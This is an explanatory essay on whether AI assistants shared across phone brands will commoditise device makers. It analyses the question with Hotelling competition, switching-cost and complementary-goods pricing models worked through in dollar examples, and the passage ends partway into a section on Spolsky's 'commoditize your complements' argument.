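# Third-party AI assistants and the commoditisation of phone makers

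## Device makers, AI assistants and the question of commoditisation

A device maker is a company, such as Apple, Samsung or Xiaomi, that sells phones or similar hardware under its own brand. An AI assistant is software, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Apple's Siri, that answers or acts on requests made in ordinary language. Several assistants now work much the same way on competing brands of phone. Some investors, journalists and executives therefore predict that if people come to do most things through such a shared assistant, they will care less which phone they have, device makers will have to compete on price, and the profit will go to whoever owns the assistant.

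A lot of money depends on whether they are right. Device makers shipped about 1.3 billion smartphones in 2025, roughly a fifth of them iPhones, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in TechNews 科技新報's *AI 浪潮下的殘酷洗牌，高昂「入場券」恐逼退小眾手機品牌* (2026). In *Apple intelligence and AI maximalism* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans put the world smartphone market at more than $400 billion a year.

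### The layers of a phone

A phone is made up of layers, often from different companies, though buyers think of it as one product. The hardware is the chips, screen, camera and battery. The operating system runs the hardware and controls what every other program is allowed to do. Apps run on top of it. The assistant is also software, and it uses a model, the trained AI system that interprets a request and produces the answer. The model may run on the phone's chip or in a data centre, and most users never learn its name.

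| Layer | iPhone | Samsung Galaxy | Xiaomi phone in mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple, including the main chip | Samsung, with a main chip from Qualcomm or from Samsung itself | Xiaomi, with a main chip usually from Qualcomm or MediaTek |
| Operating system | Apple's iOS | Google's Android, under Samsung's One UI | Android's open-source code, under Xiaomi's HyperOS |
| Assistant | Apple's Siri | Google's Gemini, beside Samsung's own Bixby | Xiaomi's XiaoAi |
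| Model | Apple's models, built with Google | Largely Google's Gemini models | Xiaomi's own and other Chinese companies' models |
| Apps | Outside developers, through Apple's App Store | Outside developers, mainly through Google Play | Outside developers, through Xiaomi's store |

Samsung depends on Google for most of its software, whereas Apple depends on another company only for the AI model. Bhutani (2026), in *The iPhone 18 Pro is the antithesis to Android’s AI era*, describes Google as having built Gemini into every part of Android, from messaging to photography. Sacra's *Who Controls the Default Assistant* infers that Samsung can integrate Gemini into its own apps while Google still controls much of the underlying AI.

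Mainland China differs because phones there ship without Google's services and local brands supply replacements. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo have connected large models to their phone systems, and in July 2026 the Chinese internet regulator published a list of seven registered AI services that run on the phone itself, according to 朝阳资本论's *AI手机大战，终点是没有AI手机* (2026). Apple's AI features, by contrast, were still missing in June from iPhones sold in mainland China, according to 爱范儿's *iPhone 一夜变成 AiPhone，但 AI 手机的未来不在手机里* (2026).

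### Commoditisation and pricing power

Suppose there are two cafés on a street. One roasts its own beans and keeps its regulars even though it charges $5 for a cup that its neighbour sells for $3.50. That café has *pricing power*, the ability to charge more than cost without losing most of its buyers to a rival. Then both cafés install the same capsule machine. If the regulars came for the armchairs, the first café can still charge $5. But if they came for the coffee, they no longer have a reason to pay the extra $1.50, and the two cafés must compete on price. This is *commoditisation*, the process by which buyers come to see rival products as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. The capsule company can meanwhile charge both cafés more if it has no close rival.

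Few phone buyers currently seem to be paying for AI. Shoppers compare cameras, battery life, speed, looks and even colour, 爱范儿 observes, and rarely order a phone because its AI is especially good. The research firm Counterpoint, whose figures 朝阳资本论 cites, expects phones capable of generative AI to make up 45% of shipments in 2026 and 52% in 2027, yet finds that AI has not given owners a strong enough motive to replace the phone they have. Features that once set the most expensive models apart have moved down to mid-priced ones, such as Samsung's Galaxy A series. AI features are becoming a commodity among phones, but that doesn't necessarily make the phones commodities, because buyers still choose between them on cameras, battery life and other differences.

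### Four ways to put an assistant on a phone

The name "Gemini" can refer to the technology behind Siri, the built-in assistant on a Galaxy phone, or an app that an iPhone owner downloads. Arguments about commoditisation go wrong when they treat these as the same, because the customer relationship differs in each. The customer relationship here means whose account the user signs into, who keeps the record of past requests, who can bill the user, and who can change a supplier without asking the user.

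A device maker can run its own assistant on its own model, as Google does on its Pixel phones. Apple tried this in 2024. As Evans described the design, Apple's own models handled anything that touched personal data, and ChatGPT was an interchangeable plug-in for general questions. The device maker keeps the whole customer relationship, but it also bears the whole cost of keeping its model competitive, which Apple struggled to do.

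A phone maker can run its own assistant on a licensed model, as Apple has done with Siri since its software release of September 2026. Apple and Google announced in a joint statement in January that the next Apple models would build on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple has been keen to show how little of Google the user meets. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters in June that Siri contains no Gemini app, no Google client code and none of the models that Google deploys to its own customers, as 9to5Mac reported. "Licensed" is a slightly loose word for this arrangement. Apple's researchers describe the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" (quoted in iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*), and the contract is for cloud computing and costs Apple about $1 billion a year, according to press reports collected in *Apple’s Foundation Models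 Will Be Gemini*. Whatever the contract's legal form, Apple keeps the customer relationship, and Google gets a fee and some leverage when the contract is up for renewal.

Some phones come with another company's AI assistant as the *default*, meaning the one the device uses unless its owner changes the setting. Gemini is the default on Galaxy phones, and Sacra's *OpenAI embedding GPT at system level* gives the example of Deutsche Telekom, which made the AI company Perplexity's assistant the default on a phone of its own. This splits the customer relationship on a Galaxy phone, since Samsung sells and repairs the device while the user signs into a Google account and Google keeps the history. An owner who moves from a Galaxy to another Android brand gets the same assistant with the same history. The device maker's remaining power is that it can choose a different default next time.

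Anyone can download ChatGPT or Claude to an iPhone as an ordinary app. The user has an account with OpenAI or Anthropic and may pay it directly, so the assistant company has a stronger customer relationship than a company that only supplies models. But the assistant can't freely read or control other apps, because iOS keeps each app in a sandbox and Apple routes actions between apps through its own tools, as Sacra's *Apple could ban cross-app agents* explains.

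Real phones mix these arrangements, and a device maker can move an assistant from one to another with a software change. The Siri app in iOS 27 opens with Siri, but users can switch to ChatGPT inside it (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Nicolas (2026, *Siri-Unterbau*) reports that the same system contains unpublished code that would let an outside app supply its own Siri extensions or replace the server model behind Siri. AppleInsider interpreted the code as preparation for letting users replace Siri altogether (2026, *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT*). As of September, Apple had not opened any of this to the public.

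### The case that any phone will do

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, made one of the strongest statements of the commoditisation claim in a column on 6 December 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *美媒：AI时代，苹果应该“革了iOS的命”* (2026) retells at length. Gurman expects plug-ins for AI agents (assistants that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to displace many of today's apps, except those for video, filming, games and other visual uses. *I’ll Eat My HomeView* (Hackett, 2026) quotes him calling the grid of app icons and the notification system "relics of a different era". OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are building what amount to operating systems of their own on top of Apple's, with their own interfaces, developers, memory, permissions and notifications. Apple might keep selling hundreds of millions of iPhones a year but lose control of the most important software on them.

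This argument depends mainly on switching costs, which are the money, time, data and habits a user loses by changing product. An iPhone owner who leaves today must buy apps again and move contacts, photos and other data. An assistant creates a different switching cost, because the longer someone uses it, the more it stores about them and the harder it becomes to replace. If that memory is kept in an account that works on any phone, the phone becomes easier to leave even as the assistant becomes harder to leave. The owner can then get the same assistant, with the same memory, on either of two handsets, and asks why one costs $400 more.

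In Firstlinks' *Is the iPhone nearing its Blackberry moment?* (August 2025), Jimmy Su, a fund manager at Platinum Asset Management, argues that Apple could become "another commoditised tech hardware provider". Su expects a tipping point at which a better agent is worth the trouble of changing operating system. App companies would also connect directly to assistants, bypassing the "toll road" on which Apple charges them. Su's worst case, however, depends on new hardware without touchscreens, such as AI glasses. If glasses replaced phones, phones would become obsolete, whereas commoditisation requires only that phones be interchangeable. Gurman expects the rectangular phone to stay.

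People who sell phones and phone chips accept part of this. Alex Katouzian of Qualcomm said in 2025 that the operating system and the apps "will start to disappear in the background" while the assistant does things for the user (New York Times, republished in The Star as *AI could make the smartphone passe. What comes next?*). Carl Pei, who runs the phone company Nothing, predicts that "the entire phone will only have one app" (Dezeen). But Pei's one app is the operating system, so a device maker could agree with him and still expect to own that app.

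### The case that the device maker keeps control

Ben Thompson made the best argument against the commoditisation of phone makers in Stratechery's *The iPhone's Last Stand*, in June 2026. The phone holds a person's messages, email and voicemail, and the built-in assistant can see what is on the screen. Siri can search all this and can act inside other companies' apps if their developers expose data and actions to Apple's system. Every other assistant is available on the iPhone only as an app, without that access. On this view, the device maker controls the hardware, the default assistant and the permissions, all of which an assistant company needs. Evans had already argued in 2024 that the model becomes the commodity, and Webster (2026) summarises the position in *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be Your Smartphone*: "The phone you carry determines the AI you use."

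Thompson concedes that Siri is not the best assistant. In Apple's demonstration it set a reminder to enter a lottery for concert tickets, whereas a leading agent would have entered the lottery itself. Thompson thinks this does Apple little harm for now, because most consumers don't want to be more productive and would rather watch short videos, for which a phone is hard to beat. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, who has an obvious interest in the matter, argues along the same lines. In September he described the ideal AI device on stage and then announced that it was the iPhone (Popa, 2026, *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone*). By October he was arguing that Siri need not be the most intelligent assistant, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*.

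This reply applies mostly to Apple. On a Galaxy, Google writes the operating system underneath One UI and also owns the leading assistant, so "the maker controls the permissions" is at best half true of Samsung. Xiaomi, with its own system and its own assistant, is nearer to Apple's position, at least inside China. The reply is also limited by users' patience. Apple's control could mean that the assistant with the most reach on an iPhone is the one Apple favours and not the one people like best. Owners will put up with a small gap between the two, but if it grows large enough, some will buy a different phone to get the better assistant, which is Su's tipping point. Nobody has a good estimate of how large that gap would have to be. Hackett does give a date for his forecast, offering in the full headline to eat Apple's new $299 home display "if most people think of the iPhone as a relic in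 five years".

### Three quantities

Both sides make predictions about measurable things, such as the *price premium*, the extra amount buyers pay for a given brand over a rival phone with similar hardware. An assistant shared across brands directly threatens that premium.

Another is the rate at which owners change brand when they replace a phone. Small movements here matter more than they appear to. If an owner buys the same brand again with probability $r$ each time, the average unbroken run of purchases, counting the first, is

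$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

A device maker can expect to sell each customer ten phones at $r = 0.9$ and five at $r = 0.8$. In this example, losing ten percentage points of loyalty would halve that number, even if the phone's price stayed the same.

The last quantity is income from services, which a device maker collects after the sale. Gurman's column puts Apple's App Store business at more than $20 billion a year, its income from the search agreement with Google at about $20 billion a year, and the number of iPhones in use at more than 1.5 billion. Together, the two sources of income come to roughly $27 per iPhone per year. This income can fall while the other two quantities hold steady. Someone who paid full price for an iPhone and will buy another already puts some of the search income at risk by asking an assistant a question instead of typing it into Apple's browser.

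## How a shared assistant changes the price a phone can command

Working out how a shared assistant affects a phone's price premium requires a model in which buyers compare two products and each seller takes the other into account when setting its price. Economists have had such a model since 1929.

### Two shops on a street

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined two shops selling the same thing on a long street, with customers spread evenly along it. The further a customer lives from a shop, the more it costs to carry the goods home. A shop that raises its price a little loses only some of the customers who live between the two, because the other shop is still too far away for the rest. Each shop therefore has a small monopoly over its own end of the street and can charge more than cost. Hotelling noted that the two merchants should want the worst possible roads, since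 their profits rise with the cost of transport.

The street can stand for taste. Hotelling called distance "a figurative term for a great congeries of qualities", and his example was cider, which some people like sweet and others sour. With phones, the person at one end of the street loves maker A's design, menus and logo, and the person at the other end loves maker B's.

The phone version needs three numbers, all in dollars. Making a phone costs $c$. The strength of brand taste is $t$, the amount by which the keenest fan of either brand prefers it when the phones are equally good. A's quality lead is $d$, the amount by which every buyer, taste aside, thinks A's phone is better. Take a buyer who stands a fraction $x$ of the way from A's end to B's. If $v$ is the basic value of having a phone, this buyer gets $v + d - tx - p_A$ from A's phone and $v - t(1-x) - p_B$ from B's. The two are equal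 at

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d - p_A + p_B}{2t}.$$

Everyone closer to A's end buys from A, so this $x$ is also A's share of the market. A picks the price that makes $(p_A - c)\,x$ as large as possible given B's price, and B does the same in reverse:

$$p_A = \frac{p_B + c + t + d}{2}, \qquad p_B = \frac{p_A + c + t - d}{2}.$$

Only one pair of prices satisfies both equations, and at that pair neither maker wants to move:

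$$p_A = c + t + \frac{d}{3}, \qquad p_B = c + t - \frac{d}{3}.$$

A's share is then $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{6t}$, and its profit per buyer in the market (counting the buyers who choose B) is

$$\frac{(t + d/3)^2}{2t}.$$

*Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton* (Schmutzler, 2024) solves a more general version, which reduces to these formulas when both makers have the same costs.

A can raise its price by only a third of its lead, $d$. B cuts its price by the same amount, so A's phone costs $\frac{2d}{3}$ more than B's. That price gap is $\frac{d}{3}$ smaller than A's lead, which draws buyers from B.

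The formulas hold while $d$ is below $3t$. At $d = 3t$, B cuts its price to cost and A sells to everybody. The formulas also assume that every buyer buys exactly one phone.

### The same assistant on both phones

Suppose a phone costs $400 to make, brand taste is worth $150 and A's lead over B is worth $300. Half of that lead comes from A's own assistant, which B's customers can't get. These round numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for Apple or any other company.

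A charges $650 and B charges $450. A sells to 83% of buyers and makes $250 on each phone, or $208 per buyer in the market. B makes $50 on each of its few phones, or about $8 per buyer in the market.

Now an AI company brings an equally good assistant to both phones. A's phone is no worse than before, but B's is $150 better, so A's lead falls to $150. The second row of the table shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one more thing.

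| Case | $t$ | $d$ | A's price | B's price | A's share | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has its own assistant | 150 | 300 | $650 | $450 | 83% | $208 | $8 |
| Shared assistant | 150 | 150 | $600 | $500 | 67% | $133 | $33 |
| Shared assistant, weaker brand taste | 100 | 150 | $550 | $450 | 75% | $112.50 | $12.50 |
| Shared assistant, better on A's hardware | 150 | 210 | $620 | $480 | 73% | $161 | $21 |

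A's price falls by only $50, about 8%, but its profit falls by 36% because it earns less on each phone and also loses customers. B's profit quadruples. "Commoditisation of phone makers" is therefore slightly misleading here, because the loss falls on the leader, while a maker with a weak assistant of its own should welcome someone else's. Samsung's enthusiasm for Gemini makes sense given these figures, as would some reluctance at Apple.

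Buyers also gain. People who stay with A save $50, and people who were already with B pay $50 more but get an assistant worth $150 to them. The average gain across all buyers is $62.50, which is more than the two makers lose between them. These figures exclude anything paid for the assistant.

Both makers do worse if the shared assistant also weakens brand taste. It might do so because people who spend less time in a phone's own menus have less reason to care about them. Taste would also weaken if A's old assistant had mattered most to A's keenest fans. Suppose it was worth $200 to the keenest and $100 to the least keen, which still averages $150. Making it available on both phones then cuts $d$ to 150 and $t$ to 100. A's profit drops to $112.50, little more than half of what it was at the start, and B is left with $12.50, having lost most of its windfall.

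In that case, both phones get $50 cheaper as brand taste weakens, but two of the usual signs of trouble, a falling market share and a shrinking premium, are missing. A's share rises from 67% to 75%, and the price gap between the phones stays at $100 because it depends on $d$ alone. An analyst who watched only the premium of an iPhone over a Galaxy would notice if A lost its lead, but not if brand taste weakened.

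### Why a better shared assistant raises neither price

Suppose next year's version of the shared assistant is worth $100 more to every buyer, on either phone. At least in this model, buyers keep the whole $100. The value $v$ that both phones have in common appears in neither price formula, because it cancels when a buyer compares the two. If A raised its price by $100, its customers could get the same improvement on B at no extra charge, so A would lose exactly as many of them as if it had raised its price by $100 the year before.

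Costs that both makers share pass through in the same way. If the assistant's owner charged each maker $30 a phone, both prices would rise by $30 and both profits would stay where they were. A cost that falls on A alone is another matter. Schmutzler's general formulas allow for unequal costs, and with the shared assistant in place, an extra $30 on A's side takes its profit from $133 to $120 and lifts B's from $33 to $40. The $30 could be a fee, or it could be search and app-store income that A used to earn from each phone and that the assistant has taken away. (How much of the profit an assistant's owner can actually extract is a question about layers, which the history of PCs and Android phones helps to answer.)

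The claim that equal improvements earn the makers nothing is more reliable for prices than for the number of phones sold. Its weakest point is the assumption that everyone buys one phone, since a real buyer can also keep the phone they already have. *On-Device AI Models Will Be The New Reason to Upgrade Your Phone* (Dubach, 2026) puts the average replacement cycle at 3.5 years. If a better assistant ran only on new phones, it could shorten that cycle, and both makers would sell more phones without either gaining on the other. If it ran just as well on a three-year-old phone, it might even give people a reason to delay upgrading.

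The model also has only two sellers, while Android has many makers with access to the same assistant. Hotelling expected this kind of profit to shrink as more sellers joined, so B would probably earn less profit in a real market than in the model.

Makers can also respond by changing the phones. Hotelling thought rivals would move closer together to win customers, and he blamed this for cider, shoes and churches that were all too much alike. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that when two shops are too close together, no stable pair of prices exists, because each keeps wanting to undercut the other and take the whole street. If the shops are placed symmetrically, prices are stable only when each shop is within a quarter of the street's length from its own end. In a version where transport costs rise with the square of the distance,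 stable prices always exist, and each shop gains by moving as far from its rival as it can. A device maker that can no longer stand out by its assistant therefore has good reason to look for another difference, such as cameras, materials, privacy or a folding screen, though it may not find one worth $150 to buyers.

### When the hardware makes the assistant better

A shared assistant may not work equally well on every phone. Good microphones help it recognise speech, and a longer-lasting battery allows longer conversations. If part of the model runs on the phone, the chip and memory limit its size and speed.

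Say all this makes the shared assistant worth $60 more on A's phone than on B's. A's lead is then $210. Its price goes back up to $620 and its profit to $161, so A recovers $28 of the $75 it lost when both phones got the same assistant. To recover the whole $75 from hardware alone, A would need an advantage of $150, as much as its own assistant used to give it. If the better parts add $20 to the cost of each of A's phones, its profit is $152. Parts that cost more than they are worth to buyers leave A worse off than before.

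Dubach argues that phones have lacked a good reason to upgrade for years and that on-device models could supply one. He expects makers to advertise the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, as they once advertised megapixels. He says the iPhone 14 lacks both the processor and the memory bandwidth for Apple's 3-billion-parameter model. The iPhone 17 has 8GB of memory and the Pro version has 12GB, which leaves room for a larger model. Extra megapixels stopped making a visible difference on a phone screen long ago, but anyone can tell whether an assistant understood a question. Dubach thinks it plausible that within two product cycles the on-device model will be the main difference between phones.

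Dubach concedes that few buyers chose a phone for its AI in spring 2026. Only 17% of Americans called AI a major influence on their purchase, and in another survey half of users were unwilling to pay extra for it.

Dubach's argument also has a gap on competition between brands, because most of its examples compare a new phone with an old one, or a Pro with a standard model from the same maker. Such differences can sell upgrades and get richer customers to pay for the Pro, but they give A no lead over B. A needs hardware that B can't buy. Apple may have such a lead because it designs its own main chip. Xiaomi and Samsung both buy chips from Qualcomm, so a better Qualcomm chip improves both phones and raises neither price. The advantage also shrinks as more of the assistant's work happens in a data centre, where the phone's chip hardly matters. Sixty dollars seems a reasonable guess for a maker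 that designs its own chip and generous for most of the others, though nobody has measured it.

### What holds an owner to a brand

Most phone buyers already own a phone and face a switching cost if they leave its brand, which the analysis so far has ignored. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces such costs to investments specific to one seller that the customer would have to repeat with another. The cost can also be purely psychological. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) cites an estimate that American households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any box. Cereal has no apps or stored data, so habit must explain much of that cost.

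Farrell and Klemperer also separate learning costs from transaction costs. Someone who has learned both iOS and Android doesn't face the learning costs again, but transaction costs, such as buying new accessories, can recur with every switch. A shared assistant mostly reduces the learning costs, because an owner who can ask the same assistant for things in plain words has much less to relearn on a new phone.

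The table splits a $200 switching cost into five parts. The amounts are guesses meant to illustrate the reasoning, and readers can substitute their own.

| What holds the owner | Cost of leaving now | With a shared assistant and portable memory | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased apps | $30 | $20 | The assistant replaces a few apps; the owner must still buy the rest again |
| Messaging | $40 | $40 | It depends on what the owner's friends use |
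| Accessories | $30 | $30 | A watch made for one brand gains nothing from the assistant |
| Stored data | $40 | $20 | Preferences and past requests move with the account; photos and health records may not |
| Habit | $60 | $10 | The owner talks to the same assistant as before |
| Total | $200 | $120 | |

Messaging is a harder barrier to switching phones for an assistant to remove. Klemperer would class it as a *network effect*, meaning that each user gains when other people use the same thing. An assistant can move its memory of one person to a new phone, but it can't move a family group chat unless the family's messaging service works there. Accessories might even make switching harder than before, if the best way to talk to an assistant turns out to be through earbuds that work properly with only one brand of phone.

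The guess about habit matters most, and it holds only if people do most things on their phones through the assistant. For someone who mostly watches videos and uses the assistant only to set timers, the $60 hardly changes and the total stays close to $200.

### Why the device maker loses less than $80

When the switching cost falls by $80, the device maker doesn't lose $80 per customer, because makers compete for customers before locking them in. Winning a customer is worth less to a maker if that customer will be easier to lose later.

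Farrell and Klemperer show this with a simple case. Two identical makers sell to one customer, who buys a phone now and another later. Neither maker can promise today what it will charge for the later phone. The maker that sells the first phone can charge its cost plus the switching cost for the second, because the rival's best offer is a phone at cost and the customer would have to pay the switching cost on top. Both makers expect this, so they compete for the first sale until its price falls below cost by the switching cost.

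If a phone costs $400 to make and the switching cost is $200, the customer pays $200 for the first phone and $600 for the second. If the switching cost falls to $120, the prices become $280 and $520. Economists call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs". In this pure form, the discount on the first phone equals the markup on the second, so the total is $800 either way and the maker's lifetime profit doesn't change.

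Something similar holds when people keep buying phones for years. Farrell and Klemperer describe a market with free entry, where new firms discount their phones to win customers and established firms make their money from the customers they already have. If a future dollar from a customer is worth 80 cents now, after allowing for interest and the chance that the customer leaves the market before the next purchase, then with a $200 switching cost newcomers pay $240 and returning owners pay $440. With a $120 switching cost, newcomers pay $304 and returning owners pay $424. The returning owner's price falls by only $16 because rivals also offer a smaller discount to attract that owner.

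Real phone makers mostly charge new and returning customers the same price, instead of selling $400 phones to new ones for $200. This single price has to be a compromise between exploiting old customers and attracting new ones. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise profits in such markets. A maker with many locked-in owners (a "fat cat" in the literature) prefers to keep its price high, which lets its rivals charge more too. Buyers know they are choosing for several years, so they respond less to a price cut today unless they believe it will last.

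So the truth probably lies between the two extremes. Let $\varphi$ be the share of its later profit from lock-in that a maker gives away in advance to win the customer. When the switching cost falls by $80, lifetime profit per customer falls by

$$(1 - \varphi) \times 80.$$

If makers give away 60% in advance, the loss is $32. The loss is zero in the simple case above, where they give away everything. It reaches the full $80 only if they never compete for new customers. Nobody knows $\varphi$ for phones. It is probably lower for Apple than for an Android brand that has to discount heavily to be noticed, which would again put more of the loss on the leader.

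Some economists would doubt that the maker loses anything. Cabral gives conditions under which switching costs make a market more competitive, among them that the costs are small and the firms patient. An early draft was titled "Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices". If the cost of switching phones were that small, an assistant that removed it could push prices up. Jeon and Menicucci study data portability, the user's ability to take stored data to a rival, and find that in some conditions it raises both consumers' gains and firms' profits, because firms spend less on winning customers. These results suggest that a fall in switching costs doesn't always hurt the seller. But $120 on a $600 phone isn't obviously small, and Farrell and Klemperer's presumption seems more likely to hold for an established brand. They admit that it rests mostly on theory, with some support from a laboratory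 experiment and no convincing evidence from real markets.

Lower switching costs are more dangerous to a leading phone maker than the lifetime sums suggest, because nearly everyone in rich countries who wants a smartphone already has one, and a challenger there must win over existing owners. Klemperer points out that switching costs do most to keep out a large new rival when the market isn't growing quickly, since the rival has to take customers from other firms. Taking $80 off the cost of switching helps every challenger.

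### Who ends up holding the memory

All of this assumed that the assistant's memory moves with the user from phone to phone, which depends on whose account it is stored in. If a device maker runs its own assistant and keeps the memory in its own system, every month of use makes the phone harder to leave, and the $200 might become $260. Such an assistant is the best lock-in a device maker has had in years, provided that people want to use it.

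Memory held by an independent company such as OpenAI ties the user to the assistant rather than the phone. *The Memory Wars* (2025) describes the extreme version, in which the assistant has learned its user's goals so well that switching feels like "a cognitive amputation". *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, without measuring the effects, that accumulated memory raises switching costs and, over time, concentrates the market in a few leading firms. It also proposes that common technical standards and rights to move one's data weaken both effects.

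Assistant companies have begun to help users get around this problem, at least when users are switching to their own assistants. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* gives people a prompt that asks their old assistant to write out what it has stored about them. They then paste the answer into Claude's memory settings, which Anthropic says takes less than a minute. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced similar tools for Gemini in March that can also import chat history. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* treats saved context as the main obstacle to switching, and copying and pasting as enough to overcome it.

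Memory therefore seems to lock users in less than the more pessimistic papers suggest. But a summary that an old assistant writes on request isn't the whole record, and its completeness depends on that assistant. Companies have little reason to make leaving as easy as joining. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) lists chat history among the switching costs that protect American AI companies, though it doesn't describe them as insurmountable. It also cites usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily change models. Closed models handled about 80% of the text there between May and September 2025, although open models reached about 90% of their performance and cost far less. Customers may be more reluctant to switch than the technology requires, or the last 10% of performance may be worth paying for, in which case the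 figures are weak evidence of lock-in.

Price theory gives another reason to take lock-in to an assistant seriously. Jeon, Menicucci and Nasr find that, for a given degree of compatibility between products, data portability benefits consumers only where firms would like to charge new customers a price below zero but can't. A phone sells for hundreds of dollars, so its maker has room to cut the price to compensate customers in advance for being locked in later. The owner of a free assistant can't cut its price any further to win users, and is more likely to keep what it later earns from locking them in. On this reasoning, portable memory would do more for people who use free assistants than for people who buy phones.

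*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) anticipates a way out of both kinds of lock-in. Users would keep their own records and share them with any assistant they chose, eventually using models that run on their own devices. The paper acknowledges that people now send their data to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls this a transitional state. The transition may be long, since few people want to manage records about themselves. If the records did move onto the phone, the device maker would be well placed to manage them, and part of the lock-in would return to the hardware.

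The device maker's position depends on whether the phone or the assistant is cheaper to leave. Suppose leaving the phone costs an owner $120, leaving the assistant costs $150, and rival phones are otherwise just as good for the money. If the maker blocks the assistant, the owner does better to change phones and keep the assistant, so a maker that knows this won't block it. If a good import tool cuts the cost of leaving the assistant to $60, the same owner keeps the phone after a block and accepts whatever assistant comes with it.

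## Which layer keeps the profit in PCs and Android phones

In the Hotelling model, two phone makers split the profit and the assistant's owner earned nothing. But a phone and an assistant are *complements* rather than rivals, meaning they are worth more when used together. Each seller of a complement gains when the other's price falls.

### The arithmetic of complements

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out in 1838 how sellers of complementary products set their prices, using the example of copper and zinc, which together make brass. *Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) applies the theory to Microsoft and Intel, and it works just as well for an assistant and a phone.

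Suppose people want the two only as a pair, and the number of buyers is 900 minus the total price in dollars. Leave out all costs, so that a price of zero means a price equal to cost. A phone maker that charges $h$ while the assistant costs $a$ earns

$$h\,(900 - h - a),$$

which is highest at $h = (900 - a)/2$. The assistant's owner faces the same problem and picks $a = (900 - h)/2$. Both equations hold only when each seller charges $300. The pair then costs $600, 300 people buy it, and each seller earns $90,000.

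If many companies instead sell phones that buyers can't tell apart, they undercut each other until phones sell at cost. The assistant's owner then charges $450, 450 people buy, and it earns $202,500. That is more than the $180,000 the two sellers earned together, because each had ignored how its own price reduced the other's sales. Buyers also gain, because the phone and assistant together now cost $450 instead of $600.

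The arithmetic is the same with the roles reversed, so a device maker whose phone nobody can copy earns $202,500 if assistants are interchangeable. Apple therefore had good reason to treat ChatGPT as a replaceable plug-in and to write code, still unreleased, that would let an outside app replace the model behind Siri.

Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues prove that two sole sellers earn equal margins even when their costs differ, so high hardware costs don't explain low hardware profits in this model. If each phone cost $90 to make, each company would earn $270 a sale, and its profit would fall to $72,900.

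Competition within a layer reduces that layer's profits only if the rival products are similar. In the paper, a second company enters one layer with a weaker product, so the pair is worth only a fraction of what it is worth with the leader's product. If that fraction is below four ninths, the newcomer has no effect on prices. At nine tenths, on the $900 scale used here, the sole seller in the other layer can charge about $405, the leader only $45 to $50, and the newcomer less than $3. An assistant's owner would therefore benefit much less from a few clearly different phone brands than from many similar ones.

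### When advertising pays for the assistant

Many people use an assistant without paying for it. The last two rows of the table show the result if the owner gives the assistant away and earns $100 per user from advertising.

| Case | Phone price | Assistant price | Phones sold | Phone makers' profit | Assistant owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller of each | $300 | $300 | 300 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
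| Phones sold at cost | $0 | $450 | 450 | $0 | $202,500 |
| Assistants sold at cost | $450 | $0 | 450 | $202,500 | $0 |
| Free assistant with advertising, one phone maker | $450 | $0 | 450 | $202,500 | $45,000 |
| Free assistant with advertising, phones sold at cost | $0 | $0 | 900 | $0 | $90,000 |

A free assistant is good for a phone maker that still has pricing power, because the maker can charge for the combined value of the phone and the assistant. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues describe something similar in PCs, where Microsoft kept Windows cheap to win owners who would later buy upgrades and Office. The low price of Windows let Intel charge more for its chips.

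The assistant's owner still wants cheap phones, but now because they bring more users. The owner wouldn't pay a phone maker just to sell more phones. In this example, a payment of $10 a phone would lead the maker to cut its price by $5 and sell five more phones, but the owner's profit would fall from $45,000 to $40,950. Such payments make more sense when a rival could take the assistant's place on the phone, as happens with search engines.

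A phone works without an assistant, but an assistant needs a phone or some other device. Chen and Nalebuff (2006) study such pairs in *One-Way Essential Complements*. They find that when each product has only one seller, the seller of the optional product keeps more than half of the extra profit that product creates. But the seller of the essential product can make its own version of the optional one and give it away, as Microsoft did with Internet Explorer when Netscape led the browser market.

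Suppose 900 people value a phone at amounts spread evenly from zero to $900 and, independently, value an assistant at amounts spread evenly from zero to $300. With no assistant, the phone maker charges $450 and earns $202,500. With a free assistant, it charges $525, sells 525 phones and earns $275,625. This increase is the best theoretical argument for a device maker to build its own assistant, even one that brings in no money directly.

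This argument depends on demanding conditions. The device maker has to offer an assistant as good as the outside one. Chen and Nalebuff's result that giving away its own version is the most profitable choice also assumes that each extra user costs nothing to serve, which is truer of a browser than of an AI model in a data centre. And because an assistant can run on any suitable phone, Apple can act as the seller of the essential product only towards owners who wouldn't leave the iPhone to keep their favourite assistant.

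### Spolsky, Christensen and Teece on who keeps the profit

In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on Joel on Software, the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." IBM built its PC from standard parts and published the details of how they connected so that other companies would make cheap add-ins. Microsoft was careful not to give IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system, DOS, so it could also sell DOS to every company that copied the PC.

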